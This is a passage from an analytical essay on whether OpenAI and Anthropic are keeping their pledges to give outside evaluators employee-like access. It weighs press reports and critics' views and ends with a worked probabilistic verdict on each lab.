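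OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It had also chosen evaluators with good reputations. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. A lab still working out the details could have said this was a first step towards Altman's pledge and given a date for the next step.

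OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets the accord's terms, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and that the programme falls short of it. Trackers should keep the wording of the first promise, because a lab can truthfully announce that it has met a weaker commitment, and readers may not remember the stronger one.

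ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced its hand. In the sentence it quoted, OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Pressure probably did play a part, since California sued OpenAI that week over what the state called a loss of control. A reporter can argue this without claiming that OpenAI admitted it.

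Anthropic's programme had critics too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and noted that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the news the best he had seen all week. Krell and Strand are judging different things, since a team of six can show that Anthropic let outsiders in even if it is too small to certify that the company is safe.

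Both programmes still have two gaps. Each lab chose its own evaluators, and a bad report might have no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need a way to report failed safety checks to people outside the company. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". How the companies respond the first time evaluators object to a launch will therefore be a better test of their sincerity than anything either company did in 2026.

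### A model verdict

A tracker could start from a 50% chance that each lab will keep its pledge, because four of the eight companies that once had conditions for pausing development had weakened or dropped them by July 2026. That may be too low, since hosting evaluators is far less of a burden than pausing development. It may also be too high for terms as demanding as "employee-like".

For Anthropic, the prompt start and the publication terms came out of one negotiation, so they should count as one piece of evidence. A lab that will keep its pledge is perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as likely to have done this as one that won't, which gives 60% to 75%. OpenAI's narrow terms point the other way. A lab that will keep its pledge is perhaps one third to two thirds as likely to have offered them, which gives 25% to 40%. These ratios are judgements, and a reader who disagrees can replace them and redo the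 sum. The published verdict might read:

> **Verdict on the embedded-evaluator pledges, December 2026**
>
> Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge. We think there is a 60% to 75% chance that on September 12, 2027, an outside team will still have at least the access that Anthropic described in October 2026, and that Anthropic will not have blocked an unfavourable finding. It started within five weeks and gave up its veto over METR's findings. But it chose METR itself, six people can see only part of its work, and we do not yet know how it will respond to a damaging report. OpenAI has taken a useful step but has not met its pledge. We think there is a 25% to 40% chance that by the same date it will have given at least one outside team employee-like access, including internal messages and conversations with staff it did not select. It chose credible evaluators and says it will deepen their access,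 but its first agreements are short and narrow, and it has set no date for broader ones. We would raise either estimate if evaluators published a finding that embarrassed the lab and confirmed that redactions had not weakened it, or if the lab delayed a launch because of their concerns. We would lower it if the lab ended access early, punished an employee for speaking to evaluators, or removed evidence that the evaluators considered essential. This verdict does not cover whether either lab will slow down. Our evidence about the terms comes mostly from the labs, the evaluators they chose, and press reports. We will review the verdict on March 31, 2027, and report the result as prominently as this one.
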